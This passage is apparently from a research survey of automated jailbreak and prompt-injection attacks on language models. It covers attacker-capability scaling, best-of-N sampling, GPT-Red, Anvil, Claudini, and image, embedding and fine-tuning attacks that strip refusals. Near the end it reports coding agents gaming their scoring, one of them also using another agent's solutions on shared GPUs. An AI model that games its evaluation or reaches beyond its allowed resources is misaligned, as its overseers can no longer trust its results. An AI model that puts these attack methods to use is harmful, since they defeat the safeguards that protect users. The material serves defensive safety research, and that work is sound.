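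The bound doesn't guarantee a success rate. Suppose that exactly one suffix in a billion works and the ideal writer always produces it. The divergence is then log(10⁹), or about 21, and with 100 attempts the bound is 0.21. Yet 100 random suffixes would almost certainly all fail. The experimental result is better evidence for LIAR than the theorem is, and it suggests that working suffixes were common on those targets.

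### Six hundred pairs of attacker and target

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied how the attacker's ability affects success. They matched 22 open models as attackers with 29 targets, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for more than 600 pairs. For each pair, they ran PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and PAP (which rewrites requests using a list of persuasion strategies) on 50 HarmBench requests, with 24 or 25 attempts per request. An attack succeeded on a request if any attempt worked, and a pair's score was the success rate of its best attack.

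The researchers first removed the attackers' safety training, because an attacker that refused to attack would look incapable. They fine-tuned each model on about 1,500 harmful examples, then on ordinary instructions. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions in 14 subject areas. The attackers scored between 15% and 62%, and removing the safety training changed each score by at most four points.

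An attacker's average success over all targets rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score, with a rank correlation of at least 0.84. Targets with higher scores were harder to break. The highest success rate against a target declined gradually as the target's score approached 62%, the best attacker's score, and fell steeply beyond that point.

For each target, Panfilov and colleagues fitted a line after a logit transformation, which turns a proportion x into log(x ÷ (1 − x)):

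logit(success rate) = k · δ + b, where δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

On the original scale, this line is an S-shaped curve. Across the targets, the median k is 1.73 and the median b is −0.79. At the median k, a one-unit increase in the gap δ multiplies the odds of success by e^1.73, or about 5.6. The curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 family also came close to the results on newer closed models from Google and OpenAI, which the researchers had left out of the fit.

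The curve's constants depend on these four attacks as well as on the models, because a stronger method lets an attacker succeed across a wider capability gap. TAP did best overall when the target was much more capable than the attacker, while Crescendo and PAP did better on the more robust targets.

A better judge inside PAIR helped the attacker choose among finished prompts but not write better ones. It therefore improved results only when the attacker could submit a single prompt. When all 25 attempts counted, it made almost no difference, because the attacker didn't have to choose.

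### What the scores may stand for

Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in subjects such as psychology, health and philosophy than with their scores in science and engineering. The researchers suggest that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasion. The evidence for this is thin. Capable models score higher in nearly every subject, so all the correlations are high, and a multiple-choice question about psychology doesn't test whether a model can persuade anyone. The attackers also answered the questions without writing out their reasoning. This probably makes their mathematics and physics scores a poorer measure of ability, which alone could weaken those correlations.

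Instruction-following is another possible explanation for the main trend. Each attack required the attacker to write prompts in a fixed format, and an attempt in the wrong format counted as a failure. The smallest models were also the hardest to fine-tune, and often produced incoherent or repetitive text afterwards. Some of them may have failed because they couldn't follow the procedure, regardless of how well they understood the target.

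Among targets, the effect of capability is hard to separate from the effect of safety training. Panfilov and colleagues lacked the resources to give all 29 targets the same safety training, and newer models tend to have had more training in both capability and refusal. Four early Llama models were far more robust than their MMLU-Pro scores would suggest, and the researchers left them out of the fit for targets. HarmBench found no relation between size and robustness within model families. A cleaner experiment would vary the capability of one base model while keeping its refusal training the same.

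A smaller problem is that the closed targets' scores came from developers and an outside tester, while the researchers tested the open models themselves without written reasoning. If the closed models were allowed to reason, the measured gap is too wide.

### What the curve predicts for people

Models improve from one generation to the next and human attackers mostly don't, so the fitted curve implies that people will succeed less and less. Panfilov and colleagues represent a human red-teamer by an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. With the median constants, the formula gives these success rates:

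| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted human success rate |
|---|---|
| 60% | 91% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

The predictions in the last rows depend on tiny differences in score. Between 95% and 99%, a few faulty benchmark questions could change the prediction severalfold. The human score is also an assumption, and nobody has shown that an exam result places a person on a curve fitted to language models. The researchers acknowledge that the attacks in this study start each request afresh, while people carry a discovery from one request to the next, as Scale AI's testers did.

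Later results only partly fit the forecast. In the prompt injection competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, almost no submissions succeeded against GPT-5 behind one of the filters, yet the entrants together beat every scenario. People can therefore still be useful testers even when few of their attempts succeed.

Extra defences can also make human attackers less successful without any change in the target's ability. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which predates the forecast, describes a red-teaming programme against a model guarded by separate classifiers. The classifiers protected the model much better than safety training alone, though people still found some weaknesses. Successful attackers tended to exploit the way the researchers graded answers, which was easier than getting past the classifiers. The prototype refused far too many requests to be practical.

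The clearest exception among attacks by models comes from Rahman and colleagues, whose small Qwen-3 attackers succeeded on 79% of requests to GPT-5.5. Under the median curve, an attacker that scores 60% should succeed on only 2% of requests to a target that scores 90%. The requests, judge and number of attempts differed, and GALA is newer than the four attacks in the study. Still, the gap between predicted and measured success is so large that the 2025 constants evidently don't apply to every new attack and model. To test the forecast for people directly, researchers would need the same testers to attack successive generations of models under the same rules.

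### Ten times the attempts or a better attacker

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They ran three attackers on the same 159 HarmBench requests, with up to 1,000 attempts per request. The first attacker uses the random text variations of Hughes and colleagues. The second, ADV-LLM, is a model trained to write adversarial suffixes against Llama 3 8B. The third, Jailbreak-R1, is a reasoning model trained to devise varied attack strategies.

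The table shows results for the random variations alongside those for Jailbreak-R1, as scored by HarmBench's classifier. The first two rows come from Beetham and colleagues, who compared LIAR with AdvPrompter, a model that writes suffixes and takes 22 hours to train.

| Target | Simpler attacker | More capable attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | GPT-2, 10 attempts: 60% | AdvPrompter, 1 attempt: 46% |
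| Average of six models | GPT-2, 100 attempts: 79% | AdvPrompter, 10 attempts: 73% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Random variations, 200 attempts: 83% | Jailbreak-R1, 20 attempts: 84% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Random variations, 1,000 attempts: 93% | Jailbreak-R1, 50 attempts: 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random variations, 484 attempts: 95% | Jailbreak-R1, 320 attempts: 95% |

On GPT-4.1-mini, an attacker without a strategy needed ten times as many attempts as one with a strategy to reach a success rate of about 83%, and twenty times as many to reach 93%. The gap grew because the attacker with a strategy gained more from each extra attempt. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker without a strategy needed only one and a half times as many attempts. The number of extra attempts needed to match a more capable attacker therefore isn't fixed, and can differ between two targets in the same experiment.

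Extra attempts did little for ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini. It beat the random variations on the first attempt but fell behind by the fifteenth, and between 200 and 1,000 attempts its success rate rose only from 67% to 75%. Feng and colleagues model the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts as proportional to N^(−α). If ADV-LLM kept following that formula, it would need almost 900,000 attempts to reach the 93% that random variations reached in 1,000. On Llama 3.1 8B, ADV-LLM broke every request. Its suffixes were apparently well adapted to the Llama family, which would explain why sending more of them to GPT-4.1-mini helped so little.

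Many random attempts can succeed about as often as experienced people. Best-of-N succeeded on 52% of requests to the circuit-breaker model RR and 67% of requests to Cygnet, compared with 51.7% and 70.4% for Scale AI's testers. Hughes and colleagues accepted incomplete answers as successes, used a narrower set of requests and adjusted Cygnet's system prompt, so the match is looser than it appears. Best-of-N also needed up to 10,000 messages per request, which a provider would notice much more easily than the minutes of conversation the testers needed.

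Skill and repeated attempts also strengthen each other. Hughes and colleagues began each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a long series of invented exchanges in which a model complies with harmful requests. This technique, called many-shot jailbreaking, succeeded only 6.3% of the time by itself. Combined with random variations, it reached a 74% success rate after 274 attempts, while the variations alone needed about 6,000 attempts to reach the same rate.

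The fitted curves give a rough conversion between attempts and general ability. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet's curve, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts multiplies the odds of success by about 2.6. On the capability curve, an attacker would get the same gain by improving from 46% to 60% on MMLU-Pro, which is the difference between Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 32B in the study by Panfilov and colleagues. The two curves come from different targets and kinds of attack, so this comparison is only an illustration.

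Measuring how success grows with attempts and attacker ability would require running attackers of several ability levels, with the same method, for thousands of attempts on the same targets. Feng and colleagues come closest, but their three attackers differ in method as well as ability, and their newest target is GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. They also used automatic judges to decide which attacks succeeded, and an attacker that makes more attempts has more chances to be wrongly credited with a success.

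## Attackers that combine heavy computation with judgment

In the prompt injection competition of 2025, human participants collectively broke every scenario, while the automated search failed on about a third. Three systems from 2026 have done far better, either against human rivals or against methods designed by humans. OpenAI's GPT-Red is an attacker model produced by a very large training run. Anthropic's Anvil runs many sessions of Claude, the company's own model, in parallel to look for weaknesses in its safeguards. Claudini, an academic project, uses coding agents to write new gradient-search algorithms. All three combine a great deal of computation with a capable language model that selects what to try.

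| System | What uses the computation | What makes the decisions | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | Reinforcement learning against many defender models | The trained attacker, which revises its attack after each response | Responses and, in some tests, the target's tool calls |
| Anvil | Many parallel sessions | Claude, which adapts within each session | Responses and scores from safety classifiers |
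| Claudini | A full gradient search for every new algorithm | A coding agent that studies earlier results | The target's weights |

### Training the attacker and its targets together

Nasr and colleagues trained their attacker models against one fixed defence at a time, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which the attacker and varied defender models learn at the same time. According to *GPT-Red*, each training scenario gives the defender an ordinary task and lets the attacker control one piece of what the defender reads, such as the body of an email, part of a file or a banner on a web page. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task.

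Without the second condition, a defender could stay safe by ignoring every email. The condition also means that both sides can fail, as happens when a defender resists the injection but abandons the user's task.

An attacker that trains against a fixed target can keep collecting rewards for the same trick. In self-play, the defenders learn to resist the trick, so GPT-Red has to find another. But the defenders may become so resistant that GPT-Red never succeeds and has nothing to learn from. If it makes 32 independent attempts on a scenario before each update, it has a 97% chance of at least one success against a defender that fails 10% of the time, but only a 3% chance against one that fails 0.1% of the time. Training against a mix of defenders probably helps because GPT-Red can still beat some of them.

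OpenAI used as much computation on GPT-Red as on some of its largest post-training runs (the training that follows pretraining). The finished attacker could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5.

One small test suggests that this training added to what a capable model could already do. OpenAI had GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5, which received only a prompt, try to make a coding agent leak sensitive data in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in more of the scenarios and used fewer tokens. Some of the search had apparently taken place during training, so GPT-Red needed less of it on each new target.

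GPT-Red also attacked a working vending machine business in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. It received a description of the system and a simulated copy whose tool calls it could watch. After refining its attacks on the copy, it used them on the real agent and achieved all three goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. Attackers using GCG do much the same when they make a suffix on an open model and try it on a closed one. But GPT-Red's simulation closely matched the real agent, and few outside attackers would have such a good copy.

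### Coding agents that write search algorithms

GPT-Red writes attack text itself. In *Claudini*, the agent writes a program that searches for attack text. The agent, in most experiments Claude Opus 4.6, starts with the code and results of 33 earlier methods, including GCG and many of its descendants. It then repeats four steps:

1. It reads the existing code and results.
2. It proposes a new search algorithm and writes the code for it.
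3. A GPU runs the algorithm with a fixed budget of computation.
4. The agent inspects the result and decides what to change.

One search runs inside another. The inner search uses gradients to test many token combinations. The outer search tests about a hundred algorithms, and the agent chooses each one after studying the results so far.

In the main experiment, the algorithms had to find a 15-token suffix that would make a model print ten random tokens. Random tokens have no meaning to exploit, so success depended on the quality of the search. The researchers also tuned 25 of the earlier methods, using 100 trials each, with Optuna, a program that chooses numerical settings by learning from previous trials. Claude's sixth algorithm beat the best of the tuned methods, and Claude eventually reached a loss about a tenth as high.

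Here, a few well-chosen trials clearly beat many simpler ones, but the two searches had different options. Optuna could only change a method's settings, while Claude could rewrite and combine methods.

Claude's best algorithm builds on an earlier method called ADC, which lets each position in the suffix hold a weighted blend of tokens and gradually pushes each blend towards a single real token, whereas GCG swaps one token at a time. Claude merged two variants of ADC and added a published technique for rescaling gradients inside the network. It then tried 46 versions that differed only in their settings, so even the agent's success depended partly on routine tuning.

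The resulting algorithms also worked on a different task, prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B. Claude and Kimi K2.6 each produced an algorithm that reached a 100% success rate, against 82% for the best tuned earlier method. On the 8B version, Kimi's algorithm reached 92% and Claude's 84%. The researchers had developed these algorithms on older, unrelated models, so the improvement was not specific to one target.

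Another experiment targeted gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe and can act as a filter for a chatbot. The suffix had to make it label a harmful request as safe. Claude developed its algorithms on a single request. The test used 40 other requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with 300 times as much computation per attack. The best earlier method, I-GCG, succeeded on 19 of them (47.5%). Algorithms from two independent runs of the agent succeeded on 30 (75%) and 32 (80%).

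On the training request, I-GCG reached a loss of 0.02, compared with 0.13 for the better of Claude's two algorithms. On the new requests, I-GCG's loss rose to 0.91, while Claude's rose only to 0.23. Claude did better there because it had found an algorithm that overfitted less.

The 80% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers reported whichever of about 100 algorithms did best on those same 40 requests. The earlier methods also seem to have run without extra tuning in this experiment, which *Claudini* warns can exaggerate an improvement. Still, a gain of 11 to 13 requests out of 40 in both runs is hard to attribute to these problems alone. An attack that gets past the filter may still fail, because the chatbot behind it may refuse.

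All of these attacks need the target's weights. They show that gradient search has more potential than GCG's default settings suggest, but the experiments did not include a closed model.

### GPT-Red and Anvil against people

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios from a public prompt injection competition run by Dziemian and colleagues. It used an internal replica of the competition arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target. None of the scenarios had appeared in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%.

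The result is about prompt injection, so it says little directly about refusals. It is also hard to turn into a statement about skill, because OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of attempts on either side or the time and pay that the people received. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the difference in attempts that would account for the whole gap is

log(1 − 0.84) ÷ log(1 − 0.13) ≈ 13

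An attacker no better than the human testers would thus reach 84% by making 13 times as many attempts. It would need even more attempts if some scenarios were harder than others, as they surely were. A program can easily make that many more attempts than a person, so the test shows that GPT-Red was more productive than the human testers, but not how good each of its attempts was. GPT-Red had also practised on many defender models, while OpenAI does not describe the human testers' experience.

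Anthropic first reported the results of its automated system in October 2026, in an update to its public list of safety goals. A fuller account followed in mid-November and introduced the name Anvil. The Chinese news report *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (智东西, 2026) summarizes that account.

The first comparison used classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic had run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses, between April and September 2026. It gave Anvil the same eight questions and tested it on three generations of classifiers. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

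Comparing Anvil with the best human submission favours the humans, because that submission is chosen from everyone who took part. But on some questions the humans were easy to beat. In one bounty, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. On the remaining four, presumably any useful answer would have beaten them. The results for the 24 combinations are also not independent, because an attack that works on one generation of classifiers may work on the next.

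Anvil could also request the classifiers' scores, which measure how suspicious a message looks. If the bounty hunters could see only whether the system had blocked a message, Anvil had more informative feedback than they did, much as GCG gets more information than PAIR by using token probabilities.

When human red-teamers fail to break a defence, their failure proves little about how it would hold up against other kinds of attacker. In January 2026, a follow-up to *Constitutional Classifiers* reported over 1,700 hours of red-teaming in which no attack got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. That was strong evidence about people working under those conditions. Anvil's results make it less reassuring, although Anvil faced later classifiers and it is unknown how it would have done against the earlier system.

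In the second comparison, attackers had to get the target to carry out cyberattack tasks in a simulated environment despite its safeguards. Two teams of outside experts worked on 22 of 24 combinations of task and target, and reported success in 11. Anvil succeeded in all 24, taking half an hour to three and a half hours for each. 智东西 reports that Anthropic later rejected nine of the experts' 11 successes because they had used another model with weak or no safeguards to write or run some of the code. Anthropic counted a success only if the protected model had carried out every step.

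That rule makes sense for testing the protected model, but it is less fair to the experts as a measure of danger, because a real attacker can also use an unprotected helper. The human success rate was 2 out of 22 under Anthropic's definition and 11 out of 22 under the experts' own, and Anvil did better under both.

In the third comparison, the testers tried to make a model reveal reasoning that Anthropic hides from users. Anvil got its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while the human experts needed about 102,200, or 235 times as many. Anvil's worst leaks and the experts' worst leaks were about equally severe.

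Luck alone is unlikely to explain why Anvil's first success came so much sooner than the experts'. If two attackers were equally good and each request succeeded independently, there would be a 1 in 236 chance that one of them, chosen in advance, would get its first success at least 235 times sooner than the other. The later results are also evidence against luck, since Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks by the time it had sent as many requests as the experts needed for one leak.

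The experts sent their 102,200 requests in a little over 27 hours, or about one per second. That is faster than people can type, so they must have sent most of them with scripts. The humans therefore ran the larger search, at least by number of requests, and Anvil won with fewer and better ones. Each of Anvil's requests took more computation to produce because a capable model reasons about each attempt. PAIR's low query count similarly leaves out the computation done by its attacker and judge.

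智东西 also reports a comparison between two automated systems on 124 cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's previous best system completed 75 and Anvil completed 118. The older system could undo a turn of the conversation, but it had no tools for reading classifier scores or exploring complex strategies. The two systems had similar budgets, so this comparison is clearer evidence for the benefit of better feedback and planning than any of the contests with people. It doesn't show how much each contributed, because Anvil gained both at once.

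All of these results come from companies testing attackers on their own models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* notes that nobody outside the company had validated the October result. Anthropic had also made beating its bounties one of its public goals, and the comparison let it declare that goal complete ahead of schedule. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and Anthropic did report serious holes in its own safeguards, but it also set the test, defined success and chose what its system could see.

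Human attackers also had different incentives. Bounty hunters decide how much time a possible reward is worth and may stop once they find a problem, whereas a program continues until its budget runs out.

### Safeguards trained or tuned against these attackers

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to improve its own models. It used the finished attacker to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6, and had used earlier versions in the same way for every production model since GPT-5.3. After this training, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI says the training did not reduce the model's general abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests.

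The 84% on GPT-5.1 and the 0.05% on GPT-5.6 Sol measure different things, so they aren't comparable as results from before and after the training. The 84% is a share of scenarios, and GPT-Red may have had many attempts at each, while the 0.05% is a share of attempts. If attempts were independent, a 0.05% chance of success on each would still give an attacker a 39% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. The tests also covered different attacks. The competition scenarios involved indirect injections, which reach the model through third-party material, whereas a direct injection usually means one the attacker sends to the model in their own message.

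A better comparison uses a single class of direct attacks that an early version of GPT-Red discovered. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. So the improvement is real, though smaller than the 0.05% figure might suggest.

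GPT-Red tested GPT-5.6 in new environments, but GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's injections and was familiar with their style. An attacker trained from scratch against GPT-5.6 Sol could find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed. Something similar happened with Meta-SecAlign, which PISmith's trained attacker broke after a simpler adaptive attack had mostly failed. OpenAI plans to train stronger attackers and to keep using human and third-party testers.

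Anthropic's work on leaks of hidden reasoning shows how far the choice of attacker can change the apparent strength of a defence. It measured successive versions of its classifiers in three ways:

| Test | Target | Earlier safeguards | Later safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that the classifier missed | Not specified | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to succeed | Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
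| Requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to succeed | Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Success rate of extraction attempts in real traffic | Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Success rate of extraction attempts in real traffic | Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

Judged by the fixed attacks alone, the problem looks almost solved. Against Anvil, which adapts, the same improvements made success about three times as expensive. Results on real traffic fall in between, with no successful attacks on one model and a drop of a little more than half on the other. Anthropic changed other safeguards during the same period, so the fall in real attacks can't all be attributed to the classifiers.

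Anvil eventually succeeds on most tasks, so the number of messages it needs is more informative here than its success rate. In the cybersecurity tests, most tasks took between 100 and 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and between 1,000 and 10,000 with them on. The safeguards multiplied the number of messages needed by at most 28. On the hardest set of tasks, Anvil needed an average of about 2,800 messages to complete a task against Opus 5 with safeguards on.

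Anthropic's tests measure how hard it is to get past the safeguards when nobody bans the attacker. An outsider who sent 2,800 suspicious messages might lose the account long before the last one. A 28-fold increase in the effort an attack takes can therefore matter much more when a provider watches for repeated attempts than it does in the laboratory.

Outsiders would also struggle to run Anvil with Anthropic's public models. When Anthropic left the attacking Claude model's safeguards on, they blocked 97% of the sessions, 85% of them at the first request. Refusals by attacker models are an old problem, but here the problem is larger. The safeguards protect against people who rent a leading model, but not against anyone who has a capable open model and can remove its safety training. Anvil was also more successful with more capable Claude models, which fits the trend Panfilov and colleagues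 found among open attackers.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) describes a test by AI4I, a research institute outside the companies, which ran four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Three judge models rechecked every apparent success and decided by majority vote. Both Anthropic models resisted most attacks. Disguising a request in a fixed way had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that kept revising the prompt in response to the target.

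The study includes no human testers, so it can't confirm that programs now beat people. It does support the companies' account of where current models are weak, because attacks that the developers could have collected in advance mostly failed, while attacks that reacted to the model still sometimes succeeded. The study also tested jailbreaks, which makes it more relevant to safety training than GPT-Red's injection results.

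### What people still contribute

Anthropic compared the variety of the attacks as well as their success. It took samples from the records of the human testers and Anvil in the biology tests, and had Claude group the attacks into 54 kinds of strategy:

| Who used the strategy | Kinds of strategy | Severity scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | Anvil had the higher average for 21 |
| Human testers only | 18 | Median 0.38 |
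| Anvil only | 6 | Median 0.65 |

People used 48 of the 54 kinds of strategy, and Anvil used 36. A test with Anvil alone would have missed a third of them, although the ones it missed tended to be less harmful. When both found the same strategy, Anvil usually carried it out better. The exact counts are somewhat uncertain, because a sample can miss rare strategies and a different model might have grouped them differently.

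Anvil may also have discovered less for itself than the overlap suggests. Anthropic's researchers could give it strategies to start from, so some of the 30 shared kinds may have come from people. The human testers had different habits, so their attacks probably varied more than those from sessions that all run on one model.

*Claudini* measures the value of earlier human work more directly. The researchers ran two agents on the random-token task, once with the library of 33 methods and their results and once with only GCG and access to the internet. These are the lowest losses each agent reached on Qwen2.5-7B:

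| Starting material | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Library of 33 methods | 0.12 | 1.06 |
| GCG and the internet | 2.12 | 6.03 |

The strongest method in the library had a loss of 3.78 with its original settings and 1.70 after Optuna tuned it. Without the library, Claude beat the original version but not the tuned one, and GPT-5.5 did worse than both. Claude also had some human help in the second condition, because it used another published attack that it found online. GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings.

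The agents invented little and made most of their progress by combining and tuning published methods. Their main new ideas were ways to get a search unstuck, such as replacing some tokens at random when the loss stops falling. The researchers suspect that agents could be more original if they could examine a search while it runs, as a person would, instead of seeing only its final result.

GPT-Red may be more inventive than the evolutionary search of 2025, which mainly adapted familiar tactics to new situations. OpenAI describes one class of direct attacks found by an early version of GPT-Red as novel. One class is limited evidence, however, and self-play creates an unusually strong incentive to find new attacks because old ones stop earning rewards.

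People also had to supervise the agents in *Claudini*. In one run, Claude ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions and began to exploit the scoring. It made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, tried many random starting points and started new searches from old solutions. The measured loss fell sharply, but the attacks did not work any better on new requests.

GPT-5.5 found a loophole within eight attempts. The 15-token suffix had room for the ten-token target, so GPT-5.5 put the target in the starting suffix. This satisfied the test without producing a better search algorithm, and the researchers told the agent to stop. Later, in the run that started with only GCG, GPT-5.5 found another agent using the same GPUs, looked up its solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers halted the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

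## When optimization acts on images, embeddings or weights instead of text

Gradient search on text often fails against well-trained models, even though it can try hundreds of thousands of candidates. Either gradients are a poor guide to what breaks safety training, or they are hard to use for searching text. Attacks on images, embeddings and weights help distinguish these explanations, because the attacker can change numbers by tiny amounts instead of swapping whole tokens.

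### Why small steps work

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A vision-language model does much the same with an image and feeds the result to the language model alongside the text. An attacker who has the weights can therefore compute how each pixel affects the loss, which again measures how improbable the wanted reply is. A common form of the standard attack, projected gradient descent, repeats this update:

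x ← Π(x − η · sign(∇L(x)))

Here x is the image, ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss and η is a small step size. Every pixel value moves by η in the direction that should lower the loss. The projection Π then moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest end of that range.

Small steps work because shrinking a step reduces the gradient's error faster than it reduces the gain. Suppose a step of length s changes the loss by −2s + 5s², and the gradient captures only the first term. With a step of 1, the predicted change is −2, but the loss actually rises by 3. With a step of 0.1, the predicted change is −0.2 and the actual change is −0.15. The attacker can then compute a new gradient and take another step. A token swap resembles the step of 1, and GCG cannot make it smaller.

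An attacker can also change many values in an image at once. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If the loss changes by an average of 0.001 per unit change in each number, moving all of them by 0.01 in the right direction lowers the loss by about 1.5, which makes the wanted reply about 4.5 times as probable.

### One language model, attacked through text and through images

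Shortly before GCG appeared, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues compared attacks on text and image inputs in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023). They tried to make models write particular toxic words. Two older text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, could change up to 30 tokens, but on Vicuna ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA at most 1%. Projected gradient descent on images, in at most 500 steps, succeeded every time on all four vision-language systems tested, some of which contained an unmodified copy of Vicuna.

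The text attacks might have failed because no working text existed. To test this, Carlini and colleagues used brute force to find token sequences that made GPT-2 write a very improbable word, then ran the attacks on the same problems. Every problem therefore had a known solution, but ARCA solved only 11% of them and GBDA 3%. Even with ten times as many tokens to change, ARCA solved only 31%.

The researchers predicted that a better text attack would succeed where earlier ones had failed, and GCG soon did so on Vicuna. But GCG tests far more candidates than the image attack, which needed at most 500 steps, so too little search can't explain why gradient search is weak on text. The image attack achieved more because each step could improve every pixel.

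Images may have had another advantage for attackers, since most safety training data is text. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models with image attacks that rely on the image's meaning. One attack, a cipher made of visual symbols, succeeded 40.9% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 10.7% for an equivalent cipher in text. This looks like mismatched generalization, which may also explain part of the gap that Carlini and colleagues found.

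### Embedding attacks on circuit breakers

An attacker can also adjust the embeddings directly. The resulting vectors usually don't match any real token, so nobody can type them into a chat window, but someone running an open model can feed them in.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) reported low success rates for such attacks on two protected models. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, doubted this result, because unrestricted continuous attacks in other fields normally succeed every time. They changed the attack in stages:

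| Embedding attack | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Different update rule and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Also checks 20 replies during the search | 100% | 100% |

The last row gives the attacker 20 chances per request, which probably explains part of the final rise, but the second row needed no extra computation. Schwinn and Geisler noticed that the original attack was sensitive to its step size and that its starting point led the model to repeat itself. Even with a smooth input, the measured strength of the defence depended on people working out why an attack was failing.

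The protected Llama model is RR from Scale AI's experiment. It resisted almost every GCG attack in that experiment, but a gradient search over embeddings broke its protection completely, though the requests and the number of attempts differed. Schwinn and Geisler consider embedding attacks an unrealistic threat to closed models and relevant mostly to open ones.

### Why these attacks seldom transfer

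Someone attacking a closed model through images has to optimize the image on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one. In 2024, two teams found that such images almost never transferred between vision-language models. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that models can respond to inputs in the same way but represent them differently internally.

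They prove this in a simple case. Suppose a model's output is w · φ(x), where φ turns the input into H internal numbers and w weights them. A second model uses Q⁻¹φ(x) and Qᵀw instead, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two Qs cancel, so the models give the same output for every input, and any change to the input affects both outputs equally.

If the attacker adds δ to the internal numbers, the first model's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). If Q is a random rotation and δ is the best attack on the first model, the effect on the second model averages about √(2 ÷ (πH)) times the size of the effect on the first, where H is the number of internal numbers. When H is 4,096, that is 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to hinder the attack as to help it.

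Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on a language model more like δ than like text, because it enters as a set of vectors. In their experiments, optimized embeddings that jailbroke one language model had almost no effect on others. Text suffixes optimized with GCG on two vision-language models transferred to 14 others, with success rates from 0% to 100%. But real models are not random rotations of each other, and image attacks did transfer between models whose internal representations were closely aligned. Using tokens makes the search harder, but every model processes the resulting text in roughly the same way.

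*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes poor transfer between models to overfitting to the one model used in the search. It reports strong transfer after restricting the patterns an image may contain and targeting the meaning of the reply instead of its exact words. According to *Mosaic* (2026), researchers have mainly tested gradient attacks on targets similar to the source model, so it is unclear how well most of these methods work on closed models.

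### How little training removes refusals

Weights are also continuous, and anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it, or train it further on data of their choice. Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GRP-Obliteration*, fine-tuned 15 models of 7 to 20 billion parameters on a single, fairly mild harmful prompt. The training involved many replies to that one prompt. On a benchmark covering 44 categories of harm, the success rate of plain requests to gpt-oss-20b rose from 13% to 93%, and the model kept most of its general ability. The effect spread far beyond the subject of the prompt, which suggests that refusals in different categories share a mechanism.

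Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared attacks on inputs with attacks on the model itself. They counted forward passes, or runs of the network, needed to develop each attack:

| Attack | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| GCG | 5,120 to 25,600 |
| PAIR, adapted to write suffixes | 1,920 |
| Embedding attack | 600 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 to 16 |

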